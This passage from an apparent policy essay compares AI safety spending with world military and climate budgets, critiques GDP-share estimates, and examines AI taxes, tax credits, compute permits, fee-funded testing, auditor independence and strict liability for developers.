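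If growth over the whole year was about 5%, GDP is now around $32.7 trillion. One per cent of that is $327 billion, and 8.1%, the average in Jones's simulations, is about $2.65 trillion.

The table gives each sum as a percentage of $2,887 billion of military spending and of $2,008 billion of climate finance. The $5 billion for the 10,000 researchers, for example, is 0.17% of the military spending and 0.25% of the climate finance.

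| Sum | Dollars a year | Share of world military spending | Share of world climate finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | $0.09 billion | 0.003% | 0.004% |
| Donors, expected in 2026 | $1.9 billion | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| Anthropic's safety computing, very roughly | $0.8 billion | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Total of the three rows above | $2.8 billion | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 researchers at $500,000 each | $5 billion | 0.17% | 0.25% |
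| 1% of US GDP | $327 billion | 11% | 16% |
| Jones's average, 8.1% of US GDP | $2,650 billion | 92% | 132% |

The $2.8 billion is incomplete, because it leaves out every other developer, every other government and the pay of Anthropic's safety staff. Parts of it may also be too high, because the donors' $1.9 billion includes some money they have promised for later years, and the figure for Anthropic is a generous six-month estimate, doubled. Even if the true total were three times as large, it would be only 0.3% of military spending.

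The last two rows compare what one country might spend with what the whole world spends. For the US alone, 1% of GDP is about a third of military spending, and 8.1% is nearly three times military spending. Jones's rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.18% of GDP, with the error in his units corrected, is about $59 billion at the current level of GDP, or 2% of world military spending.

### Whether AI safety is underfunded a thousandfold

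Some advocates calculate how many times too small safety spending is. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, that the United States should be spending 3,000 to 15,000 times more. Three OOMs are three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000.

The post converts Jones's range of 1–8% of American GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. That is roughly 2,900 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024, which is estimated at just over $100 million.

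The upper figure contains an error. If 1% of GDP is $290 billion, then 8% is $2.3 trillion, and the ratio should be about 23,000. The $1.5 trillion is about 5% of GDP, roughly what Jones's simpler calculation gives.

The denominator was probably too low even for 2024, because Coefficient Giving alone reports $168 million for that year, on its broad definition. That figure would reduce the lower ratio to about 1,700, so if we accept Jones's published range, the claim of a more than thousandfold difference would still have held in 2024.

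The thousandfold gap no longer holds at the lower end of the range. One per cent of GDP is about 170 times what donors expect to give in 2026, and less than 120 times the $2.8 billion that includes the two institutes and Anthropic's computing. It is about 470 times the $0.7 billion that donors might provide under the strict definition of AI safety. Only Jones's average is close to a thousandfold, at about 950 times the $2.8 billion. The ratio has fallen since 2024 partly because funding has grown and partly because the total now counts more payers.

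The post also divides what one country should spend by what the whole world actually spends. If every country should spend 1% of GDP, the total would be about $1.2 trillion and the ratio would rise above 400. But other countries would have less reason to fund research that America had already paid for.

The choice of numerator matters even more. The $100 billion a year that Jones prefers in his talks is about 36 times current spending, and his minimum, with the units corrected, is about 21 times. Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year for AI is less than current spending, and the recommended spending in Jones's baseline case, with the units corrected, is zero. The ratio therefore depends mostly on how dangerous someone thinks AI is and how much good they think the money would do. For late 2026, "tens of times too small" is easier to defend than "a thousand times", but it still assumes that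 the money would be fairly effective.

### What the budgets show about affordability

Governments could almost certainly afford $5 billion a year. The world's armed forces spend that much in about 15 hours. Their spending grew by 2.9% in 2025 after inflation, or roughly $80 billion. A sixteenth of that increase would have paid for the 10,000 researchers.

One per cent of GDP is a much larger commitment, but governments have committed that much when they felt threatened. Germany's military spending rose from 1.1% of GDP in 2016 to 2.3% in 2025, and Norway and Denmark each raised theirs by a full percentage point of GDP in 2025. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would force a country to give up other things, but it would not ruin its economy.

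Jones's average would require something closer to a war economy. Only four countries in SIPRI's figures for 2025 spent more than 7% of GDP on their armed forces: Ukraine at 40%, Algeria at 8.8%, Israel at 7.8% and Russia at 7.5%. All except Algeria fought wars that year. American voters seem unlikely to accept comparable spending on AI safety unless they have already seen a disaster.

Being able to afford the spending doesn't make it worthwhile, and neither budget is a reliable guide to how much should be spent on reducing a danger. Some military spending exists mainly because a rival spends too. SIPRI attributes most of the spending by Algeria ($25.4 billion) and Morocco ($6.3 billion) to the tension between them. If both halved their budgets, each might be about as safe as before. Safety research doesn't have this offsetting effect, because a method that makes an American model safer needn't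 make a Chinese one more dangerous. Estimates based on military budgets might therefore overstate the money needed for a given level of protection.

The climate total is an equally doubtful standard. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs to invest an average of $7.8 trillion a year from 2025 to 2030 to cut emissions, about four times what it invested in 2024. Giving AI safety the same share of income as climate would therefore mean matching a budget that climate analysts consider far too small.

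Neither comparison covers what else the money could buy. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do per dollar, save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. Jones uses a value of $10 million for an American life, 2,000 times as much. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing American policymakers in their own terms, by counting American lives over the next 20 years.

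The objection is strong when the money comes from a donor who can give to anyone in the world. It is weaker for a government that already pays millions of dollars to prevent one American road death, since it could pay the same to prevent a death from AI. But that government would still need evidence that the safety work prevents deaths, and comparing budgets doesn't provide it.

### Missiles, solar panels and research

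Defence ministries can spend large sums because they often buy more of something that already works. *Defense, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $40.6 billion for long-term contracts to produce nine kinds of munitions, including Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Engineers have already designed and tested these weapons, so a general knows roughly what another thousand would do. The contracts would cost about eight times as much as employing the 10,000 researchers, whose results nobody can specify in advance.

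Even defence can't absorb unlimited money at once. Between 2022 and 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon an extra $127 billion to support Ukraine, of which the Pentagon had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that industrial capacity still limits production. It calls for steady, predictable increases and says that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't achieve its priorities. Weapons manufacturers need time to expand even when their order books are full, and a research group of ten people certainly would too.

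Climate investors can also buy familiar equipment at falling prices. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by about 90% and the cost of battery storage by 93%. Abraham and colleagues credit early investment and government support with making renewable energy competitive. Supporters of a large AI safety budget could similarly argue that spending that looks wasteful at first might fund the training and tools that make later spending productive.

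The argument has some force, but solar manufacturers could measure whether each new generation of panels produced cheaper electricity, and they were selling something customers already wanted. Safety researchers have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk, and most people won't notice if the risk falls from 1% to 0.9%.

Climate finance goes mainly to technologies with a proven market. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions. Industry, farming and waste could cut emissions a great deal but receive little, because the technology is riskier or it is less clear who would pay. AI safety research is more like these neglected sectors than like solar power.

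Some safety work can be ordered in quantity, as missiles can. A government can pay for known tests on every new model, and a developer can rent more chips or move its most dangerous models to isolated computers. These purchases could use billions of dollars fairly quickly. Research on unsolved problems is harder to expand with money, because repeating an old experiment teaches much less than running a good new one, and few people can think of good new ones.

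A government that wanted to spend much more could therefore start with testing, security and computing, and expand research as more people became able to supervise it. The Senate committee's advice to increase funding steadily fits this plan, because a laboratory given one huge grant may have to hire whoever is available.

### Paying for defence

Defence, like much safety research, is a public good. Governments fund it through compulsory taxes, which people must pay even if they think the army is too large.

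Governments sometimes borrow for defence, which moves part of the cost to future taxpayers. Germany limits its budget deficit by law, but in 2025 it exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from the limit. There is a reasonable case for borrowing to fund AI safety too, because public debt is one of the few ways to make people not yet born contribute. The case is weaker if AI doesn't make future generations richer than we are, or if the research fails and they inherit only the debt.

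The cost can also fall on people who never agreed to the spending. Britain has been cutting foreign aid to increase military spending, so people in poor countries bear some of the burden of its rearmament. A safety budget could have the same effect if ministers took the money from aid or health research, even if they said the general public would pay for it.

In 2025, Ukraine's allies provided $37.9 billion in loans that they plan to recover from the interest on frozen Russian assets, so Russia would pay for some of Ukraine's defence. This follows the principle that whoever creates the risk pays, but it was possible only because the allies could reach the assets. A country that hosts no frontier AI developer and holds few of a developer's assets would find it harder to collect from one.

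### Sharing defence costs among allies

A tax works inside a country because the government can enforce it, but no authority can make a NATO member pay its share. In 2014 the members agreed to spend 2% of GDP on defence by 2024. By SIPRI's count, nine of the 32 still spent less than that in 2025, including Canada at 1.6%. The United States accounted for 60% of the alliance's total of $1,581 billion, though not all of this spending benefited its allies, because US forces also operate in Asia and elsewhere.

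Fear of Russia seems to have raised spending more than the target has. European military spending rose by 14% in 2025, which SIPRI links mainly to the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection. Poland and Latvia, which border Russia, spent the largest shares of GDP in NATO, at 4.5% and 3.6%. Belgium and Spain, which are much farther from Russia, spent about 2%.

Countries that border Russia have an obvious reason to pay first for defence, but no country's location gives it a similar reason to pay first for reducing AI risk. An engineered virus, for example, could reach Madrid as easily as Warsaw.

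In June 2025 NATO members set a target of 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% must go to core military spending, and up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. SIPRI criticises the vague boundary between the two and warns of "creative accounting". Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily towards the target. NATO also puts Canada's spending $5 billion higher than SIPRI does, and hasn't published details that would explain the difference.

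A treaty that required each country to spend a fixed share of GDP on AI safety would invite the same relabelling. A government could count spending on its tax office's cybersecurity or on a university course about the ethics of chatbots. AI developers required to spend a fixed share on safety could also relabel their research, but governments would be harder to audit because they would be judging one another.

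### Splitting the cost of climate policy

Climate costs fall on a wider range of payers than defence costs do. In 2024 commercial banks and other financial institutions provided $572 billion in climate finance, households $333 billion and other companies $327 billion. A bank that lends to a wind farm expects repayment with interest, and the wind farm gets that money from electricity customers. Households that buy solar panels pay upfront and then save on their bills. Taxpayers cover grants, cheap loans and tax breaks.

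Private finance is easiest to find where investors trust they will get their money back. According to the IEA's *The financial choices shaping our energy futures*, 85% of energy projects in advanced economies used commercial finance in 2025, compared with 67% in emerging and developing ones. Safety products that companies will buy could attract commercial finance too, but investors have no obvious way to earn a return on research showing that a popular training method is dangerous. Taxpayers, donors or a compulsory charge on the industry would have to fund that kind of work.

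The most persistent dispute is over what richer countries owe poorer ones. Governments had promised $100 billion a year, and reaffirmed that promise in 2021. In 2024 they agreed that developed countries would lead in providing $300 billion a year to developing countries by 2035. They also called for a total of $1.3 trillion a year by then from all sources, including private investors, but made nobody in particular responsible for the other $1 trillion.

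The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counted $136.7 billion of climate finance from developed to developing countries in 2024. Reaching $300 billion by 2035 would require growth of about 7% a year. But total development aid, which pays for much else besides climate, fell by 23% in 2025. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026), by the environmental group NRDC, attributes 70% of the fall to the United States and projects a further drop of nearly 7% in 2026. Some donors have tried to protect climate money from these cuts.

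Governments can't settle from the published figures whether climate finance grew from 2023 to 2024. The OECD's total rose from $132.8 billion to $136.7 billion, while Abraham and colleagues found that international public climate finance fell by 6%. Both can be correct, because the OECD counts money from developed to developing countries, including some private investment that public money attracted, while Abraham and colleagues count public flows between any two countries. A donor government can cite the OECD's total to show that it is keeping its promise, and a recipient can cite the 6% fall to show that support is shrinking.

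### Dividing $5 billion

These arguments would affect even a small international fund for AI safety. Suppose that governments shared the $5 billion annual cost of the 10,000 researchers in proportion to GDP. With world GDP at about $115 trillion, each country would pay about 0.004% of its GDP. Based on the GDP figures implied by SIPRI's percentages, the United States would pay about $1.3 billion a year, India $170 million and Britain $160 million.

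Britain would have to pay twice its institute's current budget, and the United States about 130 times its centre's. India would pay slightly more than Britain, although Britain is much richer per person. India could cite the climate agreement and say that developed countries should act first. It could also argue that the United States should pay more than its share of world income, because most frontier developers are American and the risk originates there. American negotiators could reply that the research would also benefit Indians, who outnumber Americans four to one.

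Each of these positions rests on a defensible principle, and climate negotiators have argued over similar ones without settling them. Much less money is at stake here. The United States could pay the entire $5 billion with less than two days of its military spending, and might reasonably decide to do so rather than wait for an agreement.

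## Taxes, fees and audits paid by the industry

Before any harm occurs, governments could tax AI developers, give them financial reasons to be careful, or charge them for testing and audits. Employing 10,000 safety researchers might cost $5 billion a year, about 3.7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. Members of Congress have proposed several taxes on AI, but none of the main proposals sets money aside for safety research.

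### What a government could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, from fees on the water that data centres use to a tax on robotaxis. Taxes on chips, data centres, tokens and AI revenue would reach frontier developers most directly. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes, and developers already charge many customers by the token.

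The second column of the table follows Ramzanali. The third is a judgement about where the cost would probably end up.

| Tax on | Who hands over the money | Who could end up poorer | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data centre operators, importers and exporters | Chip makers, or developers that rent the computing | Chips already installed |
| Data centres | Owners, operators and cloud providers | Developers, and towns that lose a planned site | Data centres abroad |
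| Tokens | AI companies and business users | Shareholders and customers | A developer's internal use, if only tokens sold count |
| AI revenue | AI companies | Shareholders and customers | Research, and AI that improves a company's other products |

AI companies pay little tax. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, 15 times the cost of the 10,000 researchers.

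The choice of tax could affect safety even if the government spent none of the money on safety work. A tax on chips or electricity makes all computing more expensive, including the computing that safety researchers use. A tax on revenue applies only to what developers earn from customers, so it gives them a slight incentive to move chips from serving customers to capability research, which would be worse for safety. At a rate of 3% or 4%, few developers would do so.

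A commenter on the forum post *Data Taxation* argues that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds more risk than those that follow it. To reduce risk, the commenter suggests a tax that rises with how far a new model exceeds a threshold tied to the current best model. The example measures models by their number of parameters (the learned numbers inside them), so a developer could avoid the tax by making a smaller model more capable.

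### Where the money would go

Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced one of the more detailed proposals, a token tax, in August 2026. A company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar says the two measures are meant to stop companies from gaming the tax (TaxProf Blog, *The AI Token Tax*). If a company earned $10 billion from AI services but gave away so much that its tokens were worth $20 billion, it would owe $400 million on the tokens instead of $300 million on the revenue.

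It isn't clear whether the tax would apply to a developer's own research. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to tokens that companies sell, while PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, refers to tokens processed. The second definition might include tokens used by AI agents that help build the next model.

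All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in fields such as child care, health, housing and local news. The fields also include scientific research, so an AI safety group might conceivably win a grant, but the bill reserves no money for AI safety.

Bernie Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take shares instead of cash. Each large AI company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving the existing owners' stake. The company would lose no money, so its shareholders would bear the whole cost at first.

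Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A half stake worth that much implies companies worth $14 trillion, which is plausible only because the bill also covers data centres and computing equipment. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, on payments to the public and on services such as health care, education and housing. The fund might not have much of that cash, because the bill bars payouts that would require it to sell shares, and a loss-making developer pays no dividends.

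The bill could still affect safety through the fund's votes. The fund's managers would have to promote public safety, among other goals, and could appoint directors who put safety ahead of profit. But they couldn't use their votes to coordinate competing companies' behavior, so a fund that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic could press each to be more careful but probably couldn't arrange for both to slow down together.

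The other proposals have similar purposes. Senator Ron Wyden wants to tax data centres' receipts, mainly to help people whom AI harms economically, and Representative Andrea Salinas wants to tax their electricity to fund public lands, affordable housing and the cleanup of waste sites, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Bridgewater, an investment firm, has suggested a token tax whose revenue would buy shares for the public. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed a token tax that would fund a wealth fund, but he gave no rate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund" also does not specify the tax, and Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* finds that the plan gives safety much less attention than other subjects.

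Bills that support safety work rely on ordinary public spending rather than charges on the industry. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists one that authorises $10 million for the American testing centre and another that would fund science prizes, possibly including some for AI safety.

These bills probably focus on job losses because voters can picture them. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals have the same focus, and the company announced them with $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*). But a tax designed around jobs may raise money too late for safety, because Casar's rates rise with unemployment and an AI system could become very dangerous while nearly everyone still had work.

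### How large a levy would have to be

Press reports put OpenAI's annual revenue at nearly $70 billion in September 2026 and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July, or about $135 billion together. These are run rates, which scale up a recent month's or quarter's sales to a full year, and the OpenAI figure comes from unnamed sources. $5 billion is 3.7% of the combined revenue.

| What the levy falls on | Size | Rate that raises $5 billion |
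|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $135 billion a year | 3.7% |
| Investment that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.7% |
| Electricity covered by Salinas's tax | 176 billion kilowatt-hours | 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Five large companies' federal tax breaks in 2025 | $75 billion | 6.7% |

The electricity row uses Salinas's estimate that 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $1.76 billion. All four rows assume that the levy doesn't reduce the amount being taxed. They also overlap, because the four companies in the second row build data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

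A rate of 3.7% is close to rates that politicians and executives have suggested for other purposes. Casar's 3% tax would raise about $4 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models, and Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has suggested a 10% surcharge on tokens to support displaced workers, according to The AI Daily Brief. If Congress passed Casar's tax and reserved a tenth of the revenue from those two companies for safety, the American testing centre could have 40 times its current budget.

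The levy would be affordable but noticeable. Anthropic would pay about $2.4 billion a year, roughly three times the generous estimate of its safety computing costs. Its adjusted operating margin is 11%, so the levy would take about a third of its operating profit. OpenAI would pay about $2.6 billion. It is already losing money, so its investors would in effect pay the levy until it made a profit.

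Spreading the charge over the four large investors as well would reduce what both companies pay and would probably be fairer, since Google and Meta also develop frontier models. But Amazon and Microsoft would pay for data centres that are used for much besides AI, and they could pass the charge on to the developers that rent from them.

A fixed percentage of revenue would soon raise too much or too little. If revenue doubled in a year, 3.7% would bring in $10 billion, perhaps more than the field could spend well. If a slump halved revenue, research groups would lose money they had relied on. Congress could instead decide how much safety work to fund and divide the bill among developers according to their revenue or computing. The rate would then fall as the industry grew, and a reserve could cover bad years.

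### Incumbents, foreign rivals and customers

The criticism that levies and audits protect large companies from small ones is a good objection to fixed charges. A $20 million audit would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its annual revenue, but it would take a fifth of the budget of a new company with $100 million a year to spend. A levy on revenue doesn't have this problem, and a threshold can exempt small companies entirely. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026).

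A revenue levy can favour a different kind of incumbent, though. OpenAI's AI revenue is easy to see because it sells access to models, but a company can also earn money from AI by using it to place better advertisements. Unless the law assigned a share of that advertising income to AI, the levy would penalise specialists that compete with the largest technology companies.

The second complaint is that taxes drive work abroad. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation researchers who warn that removing tax breaks for American data centres could send investment overseas, because the proposals wouldn't apply to data centres there. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries that blocking data centres would push investment abroad, but he would gladly end their subsidies because he expects companies to build them anyway. If he is right, some of the $75 billion in tax breaks does very little to increase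 construction.

How easily developers could avoid a levy by moving abroad depends on what the government taxes. A developer can move its next data centre to Norway or the Gulf more easily than it can give up American customers. A levy on sales to those customers would apply wherever the developer and its data centres were based. It would not cover a foreign company that trained a dangerous model but sold nothing in the United States.

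Developers could also pass the levy on to their customers. Passing on the full 3.7% would add 74 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. In the short run companies might pass on less. Anthropic, for example, already has more demand than it can serve, so it can charge the most customers will pay with or without a levy, and much of the cost would come out of its profits. Over several years, lower profits would reduce investment in computing, and customers would pay more for what was available.

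It can be fair to pass the cost on to users, since they benefit from AI and their demand adds to the competition between developers. But there is less reason to charge a patient or student who can barely afford a subscription than a bank that has replaced half its analysts with AI.

### Tax credits for safety

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes tax credits for companies that do safety research and for consumers who buy AI products certified as safe. It would combine these with tax surcharges on unsafe developers, who could also lose tax benefits they had already received. Without the surcharges, which fall on the industry, other taxpayers would have to pay for the credits.

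Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* proposes a more detailed version. A developer would get a tax credit worth 25% of its spending on qualifying research if it spent more than the year before, published the results and kept a public plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

In Haykel's example, a company with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research gets a $10 million credit, which it may treat as tax-exempt income. Exempting $10 million from a 21% tax saves the company $2.1 million, about 5% of its research cost, whereas an ordinary tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

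If such a credit existed and covered all qualifying research, much of it would pay for work that companies would have done anyway. A developer that raised its safety budget from $800 million to $801 million could claim about $200 million for an extra $1 million of research. Limiting the credit to the increase would reduce the claim to $250,000, but would give companies a reason to hold back spending one year to show a larger increase the next.

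Haykel's list of qualifying research also includes data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. These may be worth supporting, but a company could claim the credit without doing anything about catastrophic risk. An ordinary credit is also worth nothing to a company that owes no tax. Haykel suggests letting such companies receive cash or sell the credit, which would turn it into a public grant that the developer itself decides to award.

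### Permits for dangerous training

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph instead proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total computing they can use and sell permits for it. Developers could trade the permits, as European power stations trade permits to emit carbon.

An independent assessment would set how many permits each developer needed. Suppose permits cost $10 million each. For the same training run, a careful developer might need 80 permits, costing $800 million, and a careless one 150, costing $1.5 billion. The careless developer would save $700 million on permits by matching the careful one's safeguards, so it would gain by adopting them if they cost less than that.

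Christoph would spend some of the money on audits, testing and other safety work in countries that lack them, which the American tax bills don't do. The cap could also slow development, which would matter more than the revenue if Gan's model is right.

The comparison with carbon makes the idea look better than it is, however, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, while the same amount of computing might produce a translation tool or help someone build a weapon. Christoph concedes that computing isn't harm and that developers might split large runs into small ones to avoid the threshold. The assessments would have to measure the difference in danger, and a developer with $700 million at stake would fight hard over its score.

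The market would also have very few traders. Thousands of European factories and power stations buy carbon permits, so no single one controls the price. If only six companies trained frontier models, the richest could keep a rival out by buying more permits than it needed. A regulator could limit how many each company held, but then trading would have less influence on who got them.

### Regulators that live on fees

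Many regulators charge the companies they supervise. A drug company pays the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million to review a typical new medicine, and such fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's drug programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the industry. It charges more than $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application, and roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor.

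AI testing would be cheap to fund through fees. Assigning 50 examiners to each of six developers, at $500,000 per examiner, would cost $150 million a year, which is about 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and 15 times the American centre's budget. Fees suit testing better than general research, because a developer creates the need to test its own models but could reasonably object to paying for a study of someone else's.

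Evidence is mixed on whether such regulators favour the companies that pay them. When Congress introduced drug-review fees in 1992, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines in return. Typical review times fell by about half over the following decade, so patients got useful drugs sooner. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the paper's data. If the paper was right, the deadlines caused the harm, and they might have done so even if taxpayers had funded the reviews.

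Drug companies also have a say in what their fees pay for, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its goals with them before each renewal. To limit the agency's dependence on these fees, Congress lets it collect them only if public funding for drug review stays above a minimum. An AI testing centre could have the same rule, which would stop Congress from replacing the centre's $10 million in public funding with company money.

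Fees alone can't explain how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats the companies that pay them, because it has been accused of both strictness and leniency. Companies have long said that it is too slow and strict, and in 2024 Congress told it to charge developers of advanced reactors less per hour. Yet in 2002 the commission's own inspector general found that it had let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run past a recommended inspection date, largely to spare the owner expense. By then, workers had discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

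OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a testing deadline that would favour developers more than the FDA's does. The American centre would have to test the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block them. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty, whereas a drug company whose review is late has to wait. A developer would therefore gain from an underfunded centre, which makes a guaranteed budget especially important.

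### Who should choose the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. OpenAI names it as one of the models for a federal law under which developers would hire an auditor every year. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The auditors would need a licence and would have full access to records, staff and systems. Developers that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes, per violation per day.

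Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have independent evaluators work under the Commerce Department and help decide whether a model was dangerous enough to stop. Developers might pay the evaluators' salaries, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a conflict of interest. How serious the conflict would be depends on who hires the evaluators and who can dismiss them. A bank examiner whose agency collects fees from banks has less reason to please them than an accountant has to please a client who might hire her again next year.

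A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to check their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

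Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new ones, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Auditing AI is also harder, because a model's tendency to deceive people is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. That probably makes independence more important, since a vague standard gives a friendly auditor more room to be lenient.

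Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes similar protections for AI. Government examiners would do all the auditing at first. If enough good private auditors emerged, each developer would eventually have two for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The auditors' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked disagreement between the two assessments would trigger a review. The plan would also require auditors to rotate and restrict staff moves between auditing firms and developers.

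The plan also caps how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer. With so few developers, a strict cap may be impossible to meet. At 25%, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least four of them as clients, and losing one would still seriously hurt it. The plan would adjust the cap to the size of the market, so in the early years it might not do much to protect auditors' independence. Letting auditors do other work, such as testing banks' computer security, would make them less dependent on AI companies but might also make them less expert in AI.

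OpenAI's proposed annual audits would mainly check whether a developer followed its safety plan and the law, so even an honest auditor could pass a company that faithfully followed a weak plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore let private auditors check compliance but have the government decide whether the plan was good enough. The industry could pay for this too, but the officials doing the work would need to know that their salaries didn't depend on what they decided.

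## Liability and insurance

Liability raises no money until someone is harmed, but it can make developers spend on safety long before then. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of owing $10 billion in damages, and better security would halve that chance. The security would reduce the developer's expected damages by $100 million, so it is worth buying at any price below that. The government doesn't have to fund this spending, and the company that knows the model best decides what to buy.

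### Suing without proving carelessness

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law currently exposes AI developers to too little liability. A victim's main option is to sue for negligence, which requires proving that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would fail. A court is also unlikely to ask whether a company should have released a model at all, just as after a road accident it asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others.

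Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which would make AI developers pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. The law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers this way. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so following best practice may not be enough, and the responsible choice may be to hold a model back. Strict liability gives developers a reason to consider doing so.

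Weil argues that liability would slow useful innovation only when the expected damages began to rival the benefits. This is not quite right, because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. If a release would bring the developer $5 billion in profit, bring its customers $15 billion in benefits and cause $8 billion in expected harm, society would gain $12 billion, but the developer would lose $3 billion. It might then cancel the release unless it could raise its prices enough to cover the loss.

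The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for the worst harms from frontier models. It would apply if, in one event or over 12 months, a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and capable of such harm. Businesses that use the models would not be liable, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

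If several developers worked on the model, victims could collect the full sum from any of them, and the developers would then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified copies. This would be a heavy burden, since a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

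The thresholds exempt small companies and ordinary accidents, but they also exclude disasters that fall just short of them. If a disaster killed 99 people and did little other damage, the victims' families would still have to prove negligence or a defective product. The break-ins of 2026 would probably fall below the thresholds too.

### A company can lose only what it has

If a company's model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, the expected loss is $50 billion, and society should be willing to pay up to that much to remove the danger. But a company worth $800 billion can lose at most $800 billion, so its own expected loss is $8 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that would be well worth the money for everyone else. If the possible harm grew to $50 trillion, the expected loss to society would rise to $500 billion, but the company's would still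 be $8 billion.

Some of that $8 billion does not come from legal liability, because customers would leave a company that caused such a disaster even if nobody sued. Victims would also collect much less than $800 billion, because most of the company's value is the future profit investors expect, which would disappear. The chips, cash and buildings would remain, but suppliers with long contracts would also claim a share of them.

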